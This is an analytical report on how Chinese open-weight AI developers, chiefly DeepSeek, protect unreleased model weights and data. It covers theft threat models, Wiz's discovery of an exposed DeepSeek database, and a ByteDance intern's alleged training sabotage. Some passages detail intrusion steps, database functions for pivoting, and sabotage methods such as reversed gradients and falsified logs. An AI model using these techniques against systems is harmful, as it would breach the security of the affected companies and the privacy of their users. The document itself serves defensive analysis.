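# Information security at DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of open-weight AI models

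## What does a developer that publishes its models still need to protect?

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and several other Chinese companies develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and publish many of them for anyone to download. Information security at these companies means keeping what they don't publish from people who should not have it. This includes models still in training, source code, passwords, users' conversations, the working knowledge of staff and any finished models a company decides to keep in-house. Protecting this material matters to customers and competitors, as it does at any company. It would also matter to the wider public if a company withheld a model because it judged the model dangerous, since a stolen copy would undo that decision.

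### Weights, downloads and hosted services

A language model consists largely of its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) launched on 10 September, has 552 billion of them. At one byte each they would fill about 550 gigabytes, so a complete copy would fit on a portable drive. Anyone who has that copy can run the model and alter it. In a study of how to secure weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) found that, besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together), which the weights may themselves reveal, and enough computing power to run the model.

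An open-weight developer here means a company that publishes the weights of some or all of its models online for others to download, use and modify. It may keep much else private. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University survey of the Chinese field, that developers seldom also share their training data and training code.

With a hosted service, by contrast, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). DeepSeek both hosts its models and publishes their weights. In its September notice it retired two older models from its API and gave customers four days before it would redirect requests for another, V4-Pro, to V4.1-Flash. It cannot retire or redirect a downloaded copy. According to DeepSeek (2026), in the Chinese version of the announcement, the preview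 of the V4 family went online and became open-weight at the same time, and people who downloaded it can keep running it for as long as they have the hardware. The filters that screen a hosted model's traffic also stay on the company's servers, so they do not screen what a downloaded copy receives or produces. DeepSeek acknowledges this in its risk policy of December 2026, as 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reported for the business news outlet Yicai.

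A developer cannot take back a model it has published. If DeepSeek deleted its files from Hugging Face, the site where it posts them, people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. RAND leaves published models out of its study because guarding any one copy of them achieves nothing. A leaked model cannot be taken back either. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing cases at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in 2024.

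### The companies and their models

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, and grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that also financed it. Its newest open weights in late 2026 appear to be V4.1-Flash-1017, an October update published under the permissive MIT licence. A news briefing, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*, placed it closer to the leading models than the previous version was. Another model, V4.1-Pro, was reportedly in limited testing in November, with no release date.

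Meinhardt and colleagues' profile of the other companies was current on 4 December 2025. The companies' line-ups will have changed since, so the models below identify their product families rather than their current offerings.

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen family. Qwen3 (April 2025) included eight open-weight language models, the largest with 235 billion parameters.
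- Moonshot AI, a startup with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors, develops Kimi. Its open-weight K2 models have one trillion parameters.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University and has both large technology companies and state entities among its funders. It publishes the GLM family, including GLM-4.6 (September 2025).
- Tencent, the technology group behind the WeChat app, also develops open models.
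- MiniMax is a startup in the same field.

Companies can change their position on openness. Baidu, the search company, argued for closed models until it released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025, and nothing prevents a developer that publishes its weights now from keeping later models closed.

### What a thief would gain

Such a company's unreleased assets vary considerably in how valuable they would be to a thief and how easy they would be to steal.

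Weights concentrate more value in one place than anything else a developer needs to protect. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and the research behind the model, and can then run it without restrictions or monitoring. The value of the theft depends on whether and when the developer plans to publish the weights. Weights stolen three weeks before publication give a competitor a three-week head start. A withheld model is a finished model whose weights the developer has decided not to publish, whether or not it offers the model online. A thief who takes those weights gets something they could not have obtained by waiting.

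Training data and code are worth less on their own. Developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND points out, so rivals may already have much of it. Code can save a rival months of engineering, and DeepSeek has made only some of its code public. On 2 December 2026 it published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips. But Zhong Xinlong, an analyst at the CCID research institute, told the reporter 崔 (2026), in *热点回应丨DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速*, that several components of the full online service remain partly unpublished, including the software that balances load between copies of the model. A thief with those parts could serve the same free weights more cheaply.

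Credentials (passwords, access keys and the like) have hardly any value in themselves, but they can open the way to everything else.

Publishing a model's weights does not reduce the need to protect user records, because customers' conversations remain private after the release. In the live traffic for which DeepSeek published measurements, the average request contained 98,400 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. By RAND's rule of thumb of four tokens to three words, that is about 74,000 words of English, roughly the length of a novel. A request of that size could contain a company's source code or a set of contracts. Such records would interest blackmailers and intelligence services as well as commercial rivals.

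Staff know-how is harder to value. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Know-how is also easy to leak, because some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to be overheard in a phone call. DeepSeek has made part of its know-how public in technical reports on its models. The rest remains secret and may include the experiments that failed. The company put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, a figure that excludes earlier research and trial runs. A rival who knew the results of those trials could skip many of them.

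### How long the secret must last

A model that will be published needs protection only until its release. The stages below use V4.1-Flash as an example, and the test date comes from Yicai Global's *DeepSeek’s New Model Shows Significantly Improved Performance in Internal Beta Testing*.

| Stage | Model due for publication | Withheld model |
|---|---|---|
| Training (weeks or months) | Weights secret | Weights secret |
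| Testing | Weights secret (V4.1-Flash: in testing by 8 September 2026) | Weights secret |
| Release | Weights public (V4.1-Flash: 10 September 2026) | Weights secret, even if the hosted service opens |
| One year on | Nothing left to guard in these weights | Weights secret |
| Later | Nothing left to guard in these weights | Weights secret until the model is neither dangerous nor valuable |

The wait for V4.1-Pro has been longer. On 10 September, DeepSeek referred to it as a model still to launch. On 8 November, 59 days later, 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had begun trying it out on live users. This is weak evidence because the news item was uploaded by a user. For at least the last part of those 59 days, DeepSeek presumably held a nearly finished set of weights that it needed to keep secret.

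The longer a developer waits to publish a model, the greater the risk that someone steals it first. If the chance of theft in any one year is *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one theft in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. For illustration, if *p* is 5 per cent, the risk is just under 1 per cent over two months and about 40 per cent over ten years. Protection that is sensible for a company that publishes each model within a few months may therefore be inadequate if the company decides to withhold one.

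It is unclear when a withheld model would stop needing protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the shelf life of a technical idea as the time until something better replaces it or someone else discovers it, and a model's weights probably lose their commercial value in much the same way. The danger can last longer. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws remains a threat until defenders have fixed those flaws or equally skilled models are freely available anyway.

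### Four ways to lose a secret

The simplest leaks are accidental. Someone leaves a database without a password, or copies sensitive files to a less protected machine, and anyone who finds them can read them. For example, outside researchers found a DeepSeek database open in January 2025. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even amateurs could exploit misconfigured systems and exposed credentials.

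An outside intruder has to break in, whether through a software flaw, a deceived employee or a tampered component from a supplier. RAND catalogued 38 methods of stealing weights, grouped into nine categories, and some need no hacking. The weights are large, which helps the defender somewhat. Copying 550 gigabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 12 hours, and a company that limits or watches its outgoing traffic has a chance of noticing. Exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation, is much harder to spot when the data is a password or a page of notes.

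Insiders are employees or contractors who already have legitimate access, which someone could misuse, buy or obtain through coercion. RAND's list includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates. RAND's interviewees disagreed about many threats but broadly agreed that the insider threat was serious.

A state can also order the company to hand the material over. Encryption and access controls do little against a lawful demand, because the company itself has to unlock the files. RAND mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign government working in secret, but warns that protection is significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil. A legal order takes less effort than either kind of operation.

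RAND's five security levels measure how well a system resists intruders and insiders. A system at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, one at level 2 can probably stop most professional hackers making a moderate effort, and one at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand most standard operations by leading state agencies. Level 5 could plausibly withstand most of their top-priority operations, each of which might involve 1,000 specialists, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The levels are a poor guide to lawful demands, since a company could reach level 5 and still have to comply.

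### What the evidence can prove

Nobody outside these companies appears to have published a full audit of their security, so any judgement must rely on evidence of uneven quality.

Direct observation by outsiders is the strongest evidence. A researcher who finds an open server and documents its contents has shown that security failed on a particular date, which the company will find hard to dispute. This method cannot prove that a company is secure, because researchers see only internet-facing systems and intruders try to avoid detection. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An absence of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

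A company's own document comes next. It shows what the company has told the public it does, and customers and regulators can hold the company to it, but it does not show that staff follow it. 刘 raises this doubt in reporting on DeepSeek's policy, writing that it remains to be seen whether AI companies will keep their own safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests.

Reporting based on anonymous sources ranks lower, even from a careful news organisation, because readers cannot judge the sources' motives or tell whether two outlets spoke to the same person. Such reporting can show that an event probably happened, particularly when separate newsrooms agree on the details, but it seldom establishes how widely a practice applies or who ordered it.

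The text of a law is the easiest of these to check, and it is good evidence of which duties and powers exist. It is the weakest evidence of how well a particular company protects its secrets, because companies can neglect their duties and officials may not use their powers.

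## What did outside researchers find in DeepSeek's exposed database in January 2025?

In January 2025 Wiz, an Israeli cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database open to the internet with no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys in plain text. DeepSeek took it offline soon after Wiz warned the company. The exposure is direct evidence that DeepSeek failed to protect user records and credentials, but much weaker evidence about the security of its model weights, because nobody has shown that the database held any or that an intruder could have reached them from it.

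### How Wiz found the database

Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a ‘rookie’ cyber error* reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz published the finding on 29 January and said he had investigated DeepSeek because of its sudden fame. That week, its app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store.

Nagli began by listing DeepSeek's subdomains, the prefixes to its main web address that lead to separate services. Wiz counted about 30 that could be reached from the internet. Most hosted something harmless, such as the chatbot, a status page or documentation for programmers.

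He then checked the ports, the numbered channels through which a server accepts different kinds of traffic. Ordinary websites use ports 80 and 443, but two of the subdomains, "dev" and "oauth2callback", also accepted connections on ports 8123 and 9000. ClickHouse, a database program, uses both by default. Port 8123 takes queries over HTTP, the protocol used for web pages, and port 9000 takes queries from ClickHouse's own software, according to *ClickHouse® Networking, Part 1* (2019), a guide from Altinity, a company that supports ClickHouse users.

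ClickHouse is an open-source database that began at Yandex, the Russian internet company. It stores each column of a table separately, so a query reads only the columns it uses. This makes it fast on very large tables, and companies often use it for logs, the running records that servers keep of the requests they handle.

People query ClickHouse databases in SQL, the standard database language. They can do this in a browser, using a query page built into every ClickHouse server (ClickHouse, *Web SQL UI*). Nagli opened that page on DeepSeek's server, which required no password, and ran the command SHOW TABLES. The server returned a list of the tables he could read. Wiz reported finding the database within minutes of starting.

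An open query page is more serious than a leak of a few records. Users normally reach a database through an application that shows them only their own data, but a query page bypasses the application. Anyone using an account with full rights can then run SQL commands to read, change or delete records in any table. Wiz reported that the open database gave this level of control. It presumably judged this from the account's rights, since it did not report changing anything.

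### Why the database was open

DeepSeek has not explained the mistake. The database was exposed because the server both accepted connections from outside and had an account that needed no password. A new standard installation of ClickHouse accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, as Altinity showed in 2019. ClickHouse's chief executive made a similar point after Wiz's report, according to InfoQ's *DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information Highlights AI Security Risks*. Someone therefore probably opened the ports, on purpose or by accident.

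One possible explanation for the missing password is that ClickHouse came with a default account that had none, as Altinity pointed out in February 2025. Altinity blamed deployments that used Docker, a tool that runs programs in isolated packages called containers. An operator who connected a container's ports to the outside world could have let anyone reach that account. This would fit what Wiz saw, but Altinity inferred the cause and did not claim to have examined DeepSeek's system.

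ClickHouse's developers responded by removing the default account's network access in Docker and added the change to five releases. According to ClickHouse's current documentation, this account can connect over a network only if the operator sets a password or deliberately skips the safeguard.

InfoQ also relayed a social media user's suggestion that attackers had changed the database's settings during a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic. Such a flood does not by itself change settings, and no one seems to have published evidence for this theory.

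### What the logs contained

Wiz concentrated on one table, log_stream. Its most revealing columns were these:

| Column | What Wiz found in it |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Dates from 6 January 2025 onwards |
| span_name | References to internal API endpoints, the addresses at which DeepSeek's services take requests |
| string.values | Plain-text logs, including chat history, API keys, backend details and operational metadata |
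| _service | The DeepSeek service that produced the entry |
| _source | The origin of the request, with chat history, API keys, directory structures and chatbot metadata |

The user prompts Wiz looked at were in Chinese, though Wiz thought there could be others in different languages, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*.

An API key is a long password that a program sends with its requests to prove who is making them. It is unclear whose keys were in the logs. Silicon UK described them as users' authentication tokens, which would let a thief use DeepSeek's service at a customer's expense. Wiz used the looser terms "secret keys" and "API Secrets", which could also cover the keys that DeepSeek's own systems use with one another. Those keys would be far more useful to an intruder.

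The number of people affected is also unclear, because Wiz published no count of users or chats. One request can produce several log entries, so a million entries could represent far fewer conversations. Over the 23 days from 6 to 29 January, a million entries would average about 43,000 a day, which seems low for the most downloaded app in Apple's store. The table probably covered only part of DeepSeek's traffic, perhaps one service or, given the name "dev", a development system.

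### What an attacker could have done next

Wiz reported that it ran no intrusive queries beyond enumeration (listing what was there), but it must also have read some entries, since it could describe them. The rest of its report concerns the risk that an attacker might have copied plain-text passwords and local files from the server, and perhaps gained wider rights inside DeepSeek's systems (privilege escalation).

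Some coverage left out Wiz's caveat that extracting local files would depend on how DeepSeek had configured ClickHouse. CPO Magazine's *DeepSeek Database Leak Exposes Chat History, Sensitive Company Information*, for example, said the access made it possible to extract any local files that might be present.

Which files an attacker could have reached depended on how the server was configured. ClickHouse has a function called "file" that lets a query read and write files on the server. The function looks for files relative to one folder set by the operator, according to ClickHouse's *file*. With that restriction in force, an attacker would have got only what DeepSeek's staff had put in the folder. If the database ran in a Docker container, as Altinity supposed, an attacker who got past the restriction would at first have seen only the container's own files and any folders that staff had connected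 to it.

Wiz's example of a file-stealing command also suggests that it had not tried this on DeepSeek's server. On the day of publication, The Stack's *DeepSeek left API keys, plaintext logs exposed in easily found database* quoted the command, which used the MySQL function LOAD_FILE and would probably have failed on ClickHouse, a different database program. Wiz's post now gives ClickHouse's own function.

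An attacker might have had more success using the database to send requests to other machines. ClickHouse has related functions that fetch data from web addresses and cloud storage, and an outsider could have used them to try to reach machines that accept connections only from inside DeepSeek's network. Wiz did not report trying this either, so nobody outside the company knows whether any would have responded.

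### The warning and the repair

Wiz was unsure at first how to contact DeepSeek, so it wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find, according to Silicon UK. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Reuters it took "less than an hour", in *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*. CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* put it at "within hours". These figures are compatible, and presumably all come from Wiz. DeepSeek deserves credit for acting quickly, but it could have published an address for security reports, at almost no cost, to make the warning easier to deliver.

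It is not known how long the database had been open. CyberScoop dated the discovery to January, but Wiz did not give the exact day. The log entries begin on 6 January, but DeepSeek may have been deleting older entries from a database that had been open for longer, or someone may have opened the ports well after logging began.

Luttwak said the database was so easy to find that Wiz believed others had found it too. That is plausible, since researchers and criminals routinely scan the internet for open ports, but Wiz offered no evidence that anyone else had. CPO Magazine thought it essentially impossible to tell who else had got in, which is probably true for outsiders. DeepSeek may know more if it kept records of connections and queries, although an intruder with full control could have deleted any records stored in the database.

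Taking the database offline would not have disabled any keys that someone had already copied. DeepSeek would also have had to cancel and replace them, and it has not disclosed whether it did.

DeepSeek does not appear to have commented publicly on the exposure. It did not respond to CyberScoop and did not immediately respond to Reuters, though in the same week it publicly blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" for its trouble registering new users. No statement from a Chinese authority has come to light either. English-language coverage could have missed one, and DeepSeek may have reported the incident privately, as Chinese data law requires in some cases. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune, in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*, that Italian and Irish regulators were already questioning the company, but about its use of personal data.

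### How reliable is Wiz's account?

All the published accounts appear to rest on Wiz's findings. Journalists reported them and asked other specialists to comment. William Wright of the Scottish consultancy Closed Door Security, responding to Wiz's description, told Computer Weekly that leaving such a database open was "a rookie mistake". Nobody else seems to have published an examination of the system, and outsiders could no longer examine it after DeepSeek closed it.

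Wiz also stood to gain from the publicity, since it sells products that find this kind of mistake and ended its post with an invitation to book a demonstration. This is a reason for caution about its more alarming language and the harm it imagined. There is less reason to doubt the basic finding. Wiz named the subdomains, ports and columns, so DeepSeek could easily have contradicted it, and there is no sign that it did. ClickHouse's developers also took the report seriously enough to change their software.

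### Could the database have led to model weights?

Wiz did not mention finding model weights, which would be very hard to fit into a table like this one. A million log entries could hold a 500-gigabyte model only if they averaged half a megabyte each, about as much text as a novel. A log database would also be an unusual place to keep a model, though the server had other tables, which Wiz did not describe.

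DeepSeek's best-known weights were already public because it had released its R1 model openly, as SecurityWeek's *Unprotected DeepSeek Database Exposed Chats, Other Sensitive Information* noted. The weights worth stealing in January 2025 were therefore those of models that DeepSeek was still training or testing.

A stolen key could have led to them only if it belonged to one of DeepSeek's own systems, because a customer's key gives access only to the hosted service. An internal key might have opened a file store, provided it was still valid, carried the necessary permissions and worked from outside the company's network. Wiz did not report testing any of the keys. An intruder might have learned where to look from the directory structures in the logs, but would still have needed a way to gain access.

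An intruder's other route would have been to take control of the server itself and try to move from there to the machines that stored unreleased weights. Success would have depended on how DeepSeek had arranged its internal network. Careful companies separate the servers that face the public from those that train models, with a firewall that lets through only the traffic each side needs. On a flat network, which has no such barriers, any machine can contact any other.

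*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on a computing cluster, describes 180 storage servers running a shared file system called 3FS. By design, every client (a machine that uses the file system) can reach every storage service. DeepSeek's *Open Infra Index*, a guide to the software it has made public, says 3FS is used to save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights made during training, and to fetch stored data when V3 and R1 answer users, among other jobs. DeepSeek said in an overview from early 2025, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* (2025), that all its nodes served users at peak hours in the daytime and that it moved some to research and training at night.

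These details suggest that DeepSeek did not keep its serving and training machines permanently apart, so an intruder who took over a serving machine might have been close to unreleased weights. DeepSeek reported peak speeds within the cluster of more than 40 gibibytes a second for a single client. At that rate, a 500-gigabyte checkpoint takes about 12 seconds to read. Copying it out of the cluster over an ordinary internet connection would take hours.

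But the log server may not have been near that cluster. DeepSeek designed 3FS for a specialised high-speed network that a log database does not need, and it could have kept the logs in another building or on a rented cloud server. Even if the log server could contact a storage server, it might have lacked permission to read the files there. DeepSeek has not disclosed where the log server was or what it could reach, and no public evidence establishes either.

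For someone to have stolen unreleased weights by way of the server, all of the following would have had to be true:

1. The intruder could run queries on the log database.
2. Those queries gave the intruder control of the server, or a way to send requests through it.
3. The server could reach the storage that held the weights.
4. The storage system let the intruder read them.
5. The intruder could copy hundreds of gigabytes out before anyone intervened.

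Wiz demonstrated only the first of the five conditions. If the other four were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, a figure used only for illustration, the chance of all four being true would be about 6 per cent. However, the conditions are unlikely to be independent. Staff who leave a database without a password may be just as careless about permissions and monitoring, which would make the chance of all four higher than this calculation suggests.

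The exposure matters even if the database gave no access to other systems, because several ordinary precautions failed at once. A firewall would have blocked the ports, a password would have stopped anyone who got past it, and software that removes secrets from logs would have left less to steal. Wiz found the database within minutes, so DeepSeek seems either not to have scanned its own subdomains or not to have acted on the results. RAND designed its security levels for model weights, but the log database would have failed even the lowest level, which is meant to stop amateurs.

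But mistakes like this are common. The Stack noted that misconfiguration is among the biggest causes of cloud data breaches and that Microsoft, which has far more security staff than DeepSeek, had made a similar mistake. A company may also guard its training cluster much better than its logs, or it may see little reason to if it expects to publish the weights within months. The exposed database is good evidence that DeepSeek's basic security was poor in January 2025, and weak evidence that its unreleased weights were poorly protected.

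## Have there been other security failures at Chinese open-weight developers?

DeepSeek had other security problems besides the open database. In early 2025 an attack disrupted its service, and outside testers found basic encryption mistakes in its iPhone app. A few months earlier, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had dismissed an intern for sabotaging the training of AI models. No public evidence shows that any of these failures let an unauthorized person obtain unreleased weights. The ByteDance case comes closest, because the intern's former colleagues say he altered weights inside the company's training system.

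An attack on availability keeps people from using a service but doesn't steal anything. Mishandling user data harms customers and may reflect careless habits elsewhere in the company. Only the loss of unreleased assets, or damage to them, is direct evidence of how well a company protects its weights.

| Case | What it affected | Who made it public | Were weights involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on DeepSeek, January 2025 | Availability | DeepSeek | No |
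| DeepSeek's iPhone app, February 2025 | User data | NowSecure, a testing company | No |
| Tampering at ByteDance, 2024 | Unreleased assets | A report on WeChat | Colleagues allege tampering; nobody alleges theft |
| Deletion at an unnamed Beijing company, 2024 | Unreleased assets | Press reports of a trial | No, training data |
| Traces of a new DeepSeek model, January 2026 | Unreleased assets | Outside developers | No, design hints |
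| DeepSeek founder's remarks, July 2026 | Business information | Social media posts | No |

### The attack on DeepSeek's service

On 27 January 2025, DeepSeek announced on its status page that it was limiting new registrations because of attacks, though existing users could still log in, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. DeepSeek did not identify the attackers or describe their method. The disruption lasted several days.

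Two Chinese security companies supplied some of the missing detail. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* reported that NSFocus detected three waves of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) traffic, sent from many machines at once, on 25, 26 and 27 January. *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025), from the state-run Global Times, reported that XLab dated the first attacks to 3 or 4 January. XLab also saw at least two botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines, join in on 30 January, when attack commands rose more than a hundredfold from two days before, according to the same article. The dates are compatible because NSFocus was describing traffic to a single address. DeepSeek's sudden popularity probably slowed the service as well, and outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

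A flood of traffic can take a service offline without giving the attacker access to its systems, so DeepSeek could have gone offline even if its weights were perfectly protected. Attackers sometimes use these floods to distract staff during a break-in, but nobody seems to have published evidence that this happened at DeepSeek.

### The iPhone app

On 6 February 2025, NowSecure, a Chicago company that screens mobile apps for its clients, reported that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data unencrypted. The developers had switched off App Transport Security, the iPhone's built-in protection against apps sending sensitive data over unencrypted connections, for the whole app. Anyone controlling a network the data passed through, such as a café's Wi-Fi, could have read or changed it. NowSecure (2025) described it as sensitive user data, while the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) specified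 information about the user's device.

The app did encrypt some data, but it used 3DES, an outdated cipher, and the developers had written the key into the app's code. 3DES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so anyone who extracted the key from a downloaded copy of the app could decrypt that data. NowSecure also found that the app stored usernames, passwords and encryption keys insecurely.

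NowSecure sells this kind of testing and used the announcement to offer a free trial. A week later, the IT department at the University of Waterloo in Canada told staff and students to delete the app and said it had independently confirmed one of NowSecure's findings, the missing transport encryption (*DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses*, 2025). KrebsOnSecurity asked DeepSeek and Apple for comment and published no reply from either.

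NowSecure's founder, Andrew Hoog, concluded that DeepSeek gave security and privacy "virtually no priority", but a test of one app can't establish that much. Still, in both the app and the log database, DeepSeek's staff left keys where an outsider with ordinary tools could read them. A routine check before launch would probably have caught this. How much this implies about the training cluster depends on whether the same people manage it under the same rules, which DeepSeek has not disclosed.

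### Insiders at ByteDance and elsewhere

ByteDance has published the weights of some of its models, but not its main Doubao models. In October 2024, a report spread on WeChat that someone had sabotaged the company's AI training. ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with training that summer, but said that rumours of damage involving more than 8,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for training) and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated (TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024)). It sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, alleging that he had tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. ByteDance said its official projects were not affected (TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024)).

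The intern, Tian Keyu, gave his side in a podcast on 12 October 2026. He admitted stopping or freezing another intern's jobs about five times over roughly ten days, using a program GPT had written. He said that intern had been taking other people's computing time and shutting down their programs, and he denied touching anyone else's experiments.

Former colleagues published a very different account on GitHub the same day, under their own names. They date the sabotage from March 2024 to the end of July, according to Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026). It began, they say, with LlamaGen, a research project on generating images, where Tian mixed random noise into the weights of the text encoder, the component that converts a written prompt into numbers. From April he allegedly turned to Goku, a larger project on generating video. The colleagues describe several kinds of tampering, based on files they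 found in his personal directory:

- Training normally adjusts the weights in whichever direction reduces the model's error. Altered code moved them in the direction that increased it.
- Other code doubled the size of each adjustment while the logs continued to show normal values.
- The training software should shuffle its data in a repeatable order, so that engineers can replay a failed run. Tian allegedly tied the order to the current time, which made the faults impossible to reproduce.
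- Very occasionally, a machine would skip a step in which all the machines exchange results, and the whole job would freeze.
- A back door on a shared disk accepted commands from a distance.

Rare faults are especially hard to trace in a large cluster. Suppose each of 100 machines has a one-in-a-million chance of skipping the exchange at each step. The job would then freeze about once every 10,000 steps, probably on a different machine each time, which would look much like failing hardware.

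The colleagues say a team member discovered the tampering by chance on 30 July, after noticing altered code on one machine while looking into a faulty job. According to them, login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports this account. Its reporter checked the backgrounds of three signatories and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku paper. That is good evidence that the document came from people who were there, though not that every allegation in it is correct. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when the article appeared.

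A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages. Bloomberg reviewed the ruling, according to ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The award is a sixteenth of what ByteDance had sought, and the court rejected its demand for a public apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending on 13 October 2026.

Nobody has accused Tian of copying weights. But someone who can overwrite a file can usually read it too, so if the colleagues are right, an intern had enough access to copy at least some of the weights. Training runs failed for months, and engineers looking for the cause did not find it until the end of July. Someone who only copied weights would not have caused those failures and might have escaped notice for much longer. ByteDance may have tightened its controls since 2024.

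IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), relaying a Red Star News report in August, described the imprisonment of another insider in what it called Beijing's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model. An algorithm engineer surnamed Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months and had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. According to DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*, Wang logged in to a disused server cluster without permission in September 2024 and deleted 89 terabytes of another department's training data. An AI model wrote that summary, which calls the deletion a mistake. That seems hard to reconcile with such a long sentence, so the details should be treated with caution. The reports do not name the employer, so it is unclear whether it publishes any models.

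### Early sightings and a leaked conversation

In January 2026 developers noticed an unfamiliar name, MODEL1, in FlashMLA, a software library that DeepSeek publishes on GitHub. The code listed MODEL1 alongside V3.2, then a current model, but handled the two differently. For example, it used a different layout for the KV cache, a model's working memory of the text it has processed. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026) described this as a sign of a new flagship. DeepSeek published preview versions of V4 about three months later (The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*), and MODEL1 may well have been V4.

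Competitors may have learned a few design choices early, but they got no weights, and DeepSeek may not have made a mistake. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025. The developers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, had publicly added support for it three weeks earlier, and a public tool for Apple's chips had its first Qwen3 code more than a month before the release. In *Qwen 3 offers a case study*, the programmer Simon Willison praised this as unusually good coordination. Software has to match a model's architecture to run it, so open-weight developers have a reason to disclose some details early, though only for models they intend to release.

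In July 2026, social media posts attributed remarks to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about the company's reliance on Nvidia chips and the gap between China and the United States in AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*). Liang had reportedly made the remarks during the company's first funding round, which raised $7 billion. DeepSeek suspended its second round in response to the leak. *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (China Money Network, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had not confirmed that the posts were genuine and that DeepSeek had not answered Bloomberg's questions. By early August the company had reportedly restarted the round, according to DoNews.

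If the posts were genuine, the source was probably someone who had attended an investor meeting or heard about it afterwards, so better server security would not have prevented the leak.

### Comparison with American developers

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage for the benefit of the Chinese government (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*). Prosecutors argued that he had copied thousands of internal documents into Apple's Notes app, then uploaded them as PDFs to his personal computer. His lawyer disagreed with the verdict. The method worked even at Google, but it suits documents and would be hopeless for hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

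In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to *AI and Cybersecurity* in Communications of the ACM. OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, but did not accuse it of a breach. Distillation matters less to a company whose best model anyone can download, but it would matter to a Chinese developer that withheld a model's weights and sold access online, because customers could use the model's answers to reproduce some of its abilities.

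In February 2025 someone on a dark-web forum offered what they claimed were 20 million OpenAI logins. Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* described the claim as unverified, and OpenAI said it was taking the claim seriously. Even if the logins were genuine, they would not prove that OpenAI was breached, because criminals also collect passwords from customers' infected computers.

The leaks of model weights that RAND cited were at Meta and Mistral, not at Chinese companies. On the public evidence, the Chinese record does not look unusually bad. But that evidence cannot support a ranking of countries, because nobody knows what share of each country's failures has become public.

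### Why few known incidents may mean little disclosure

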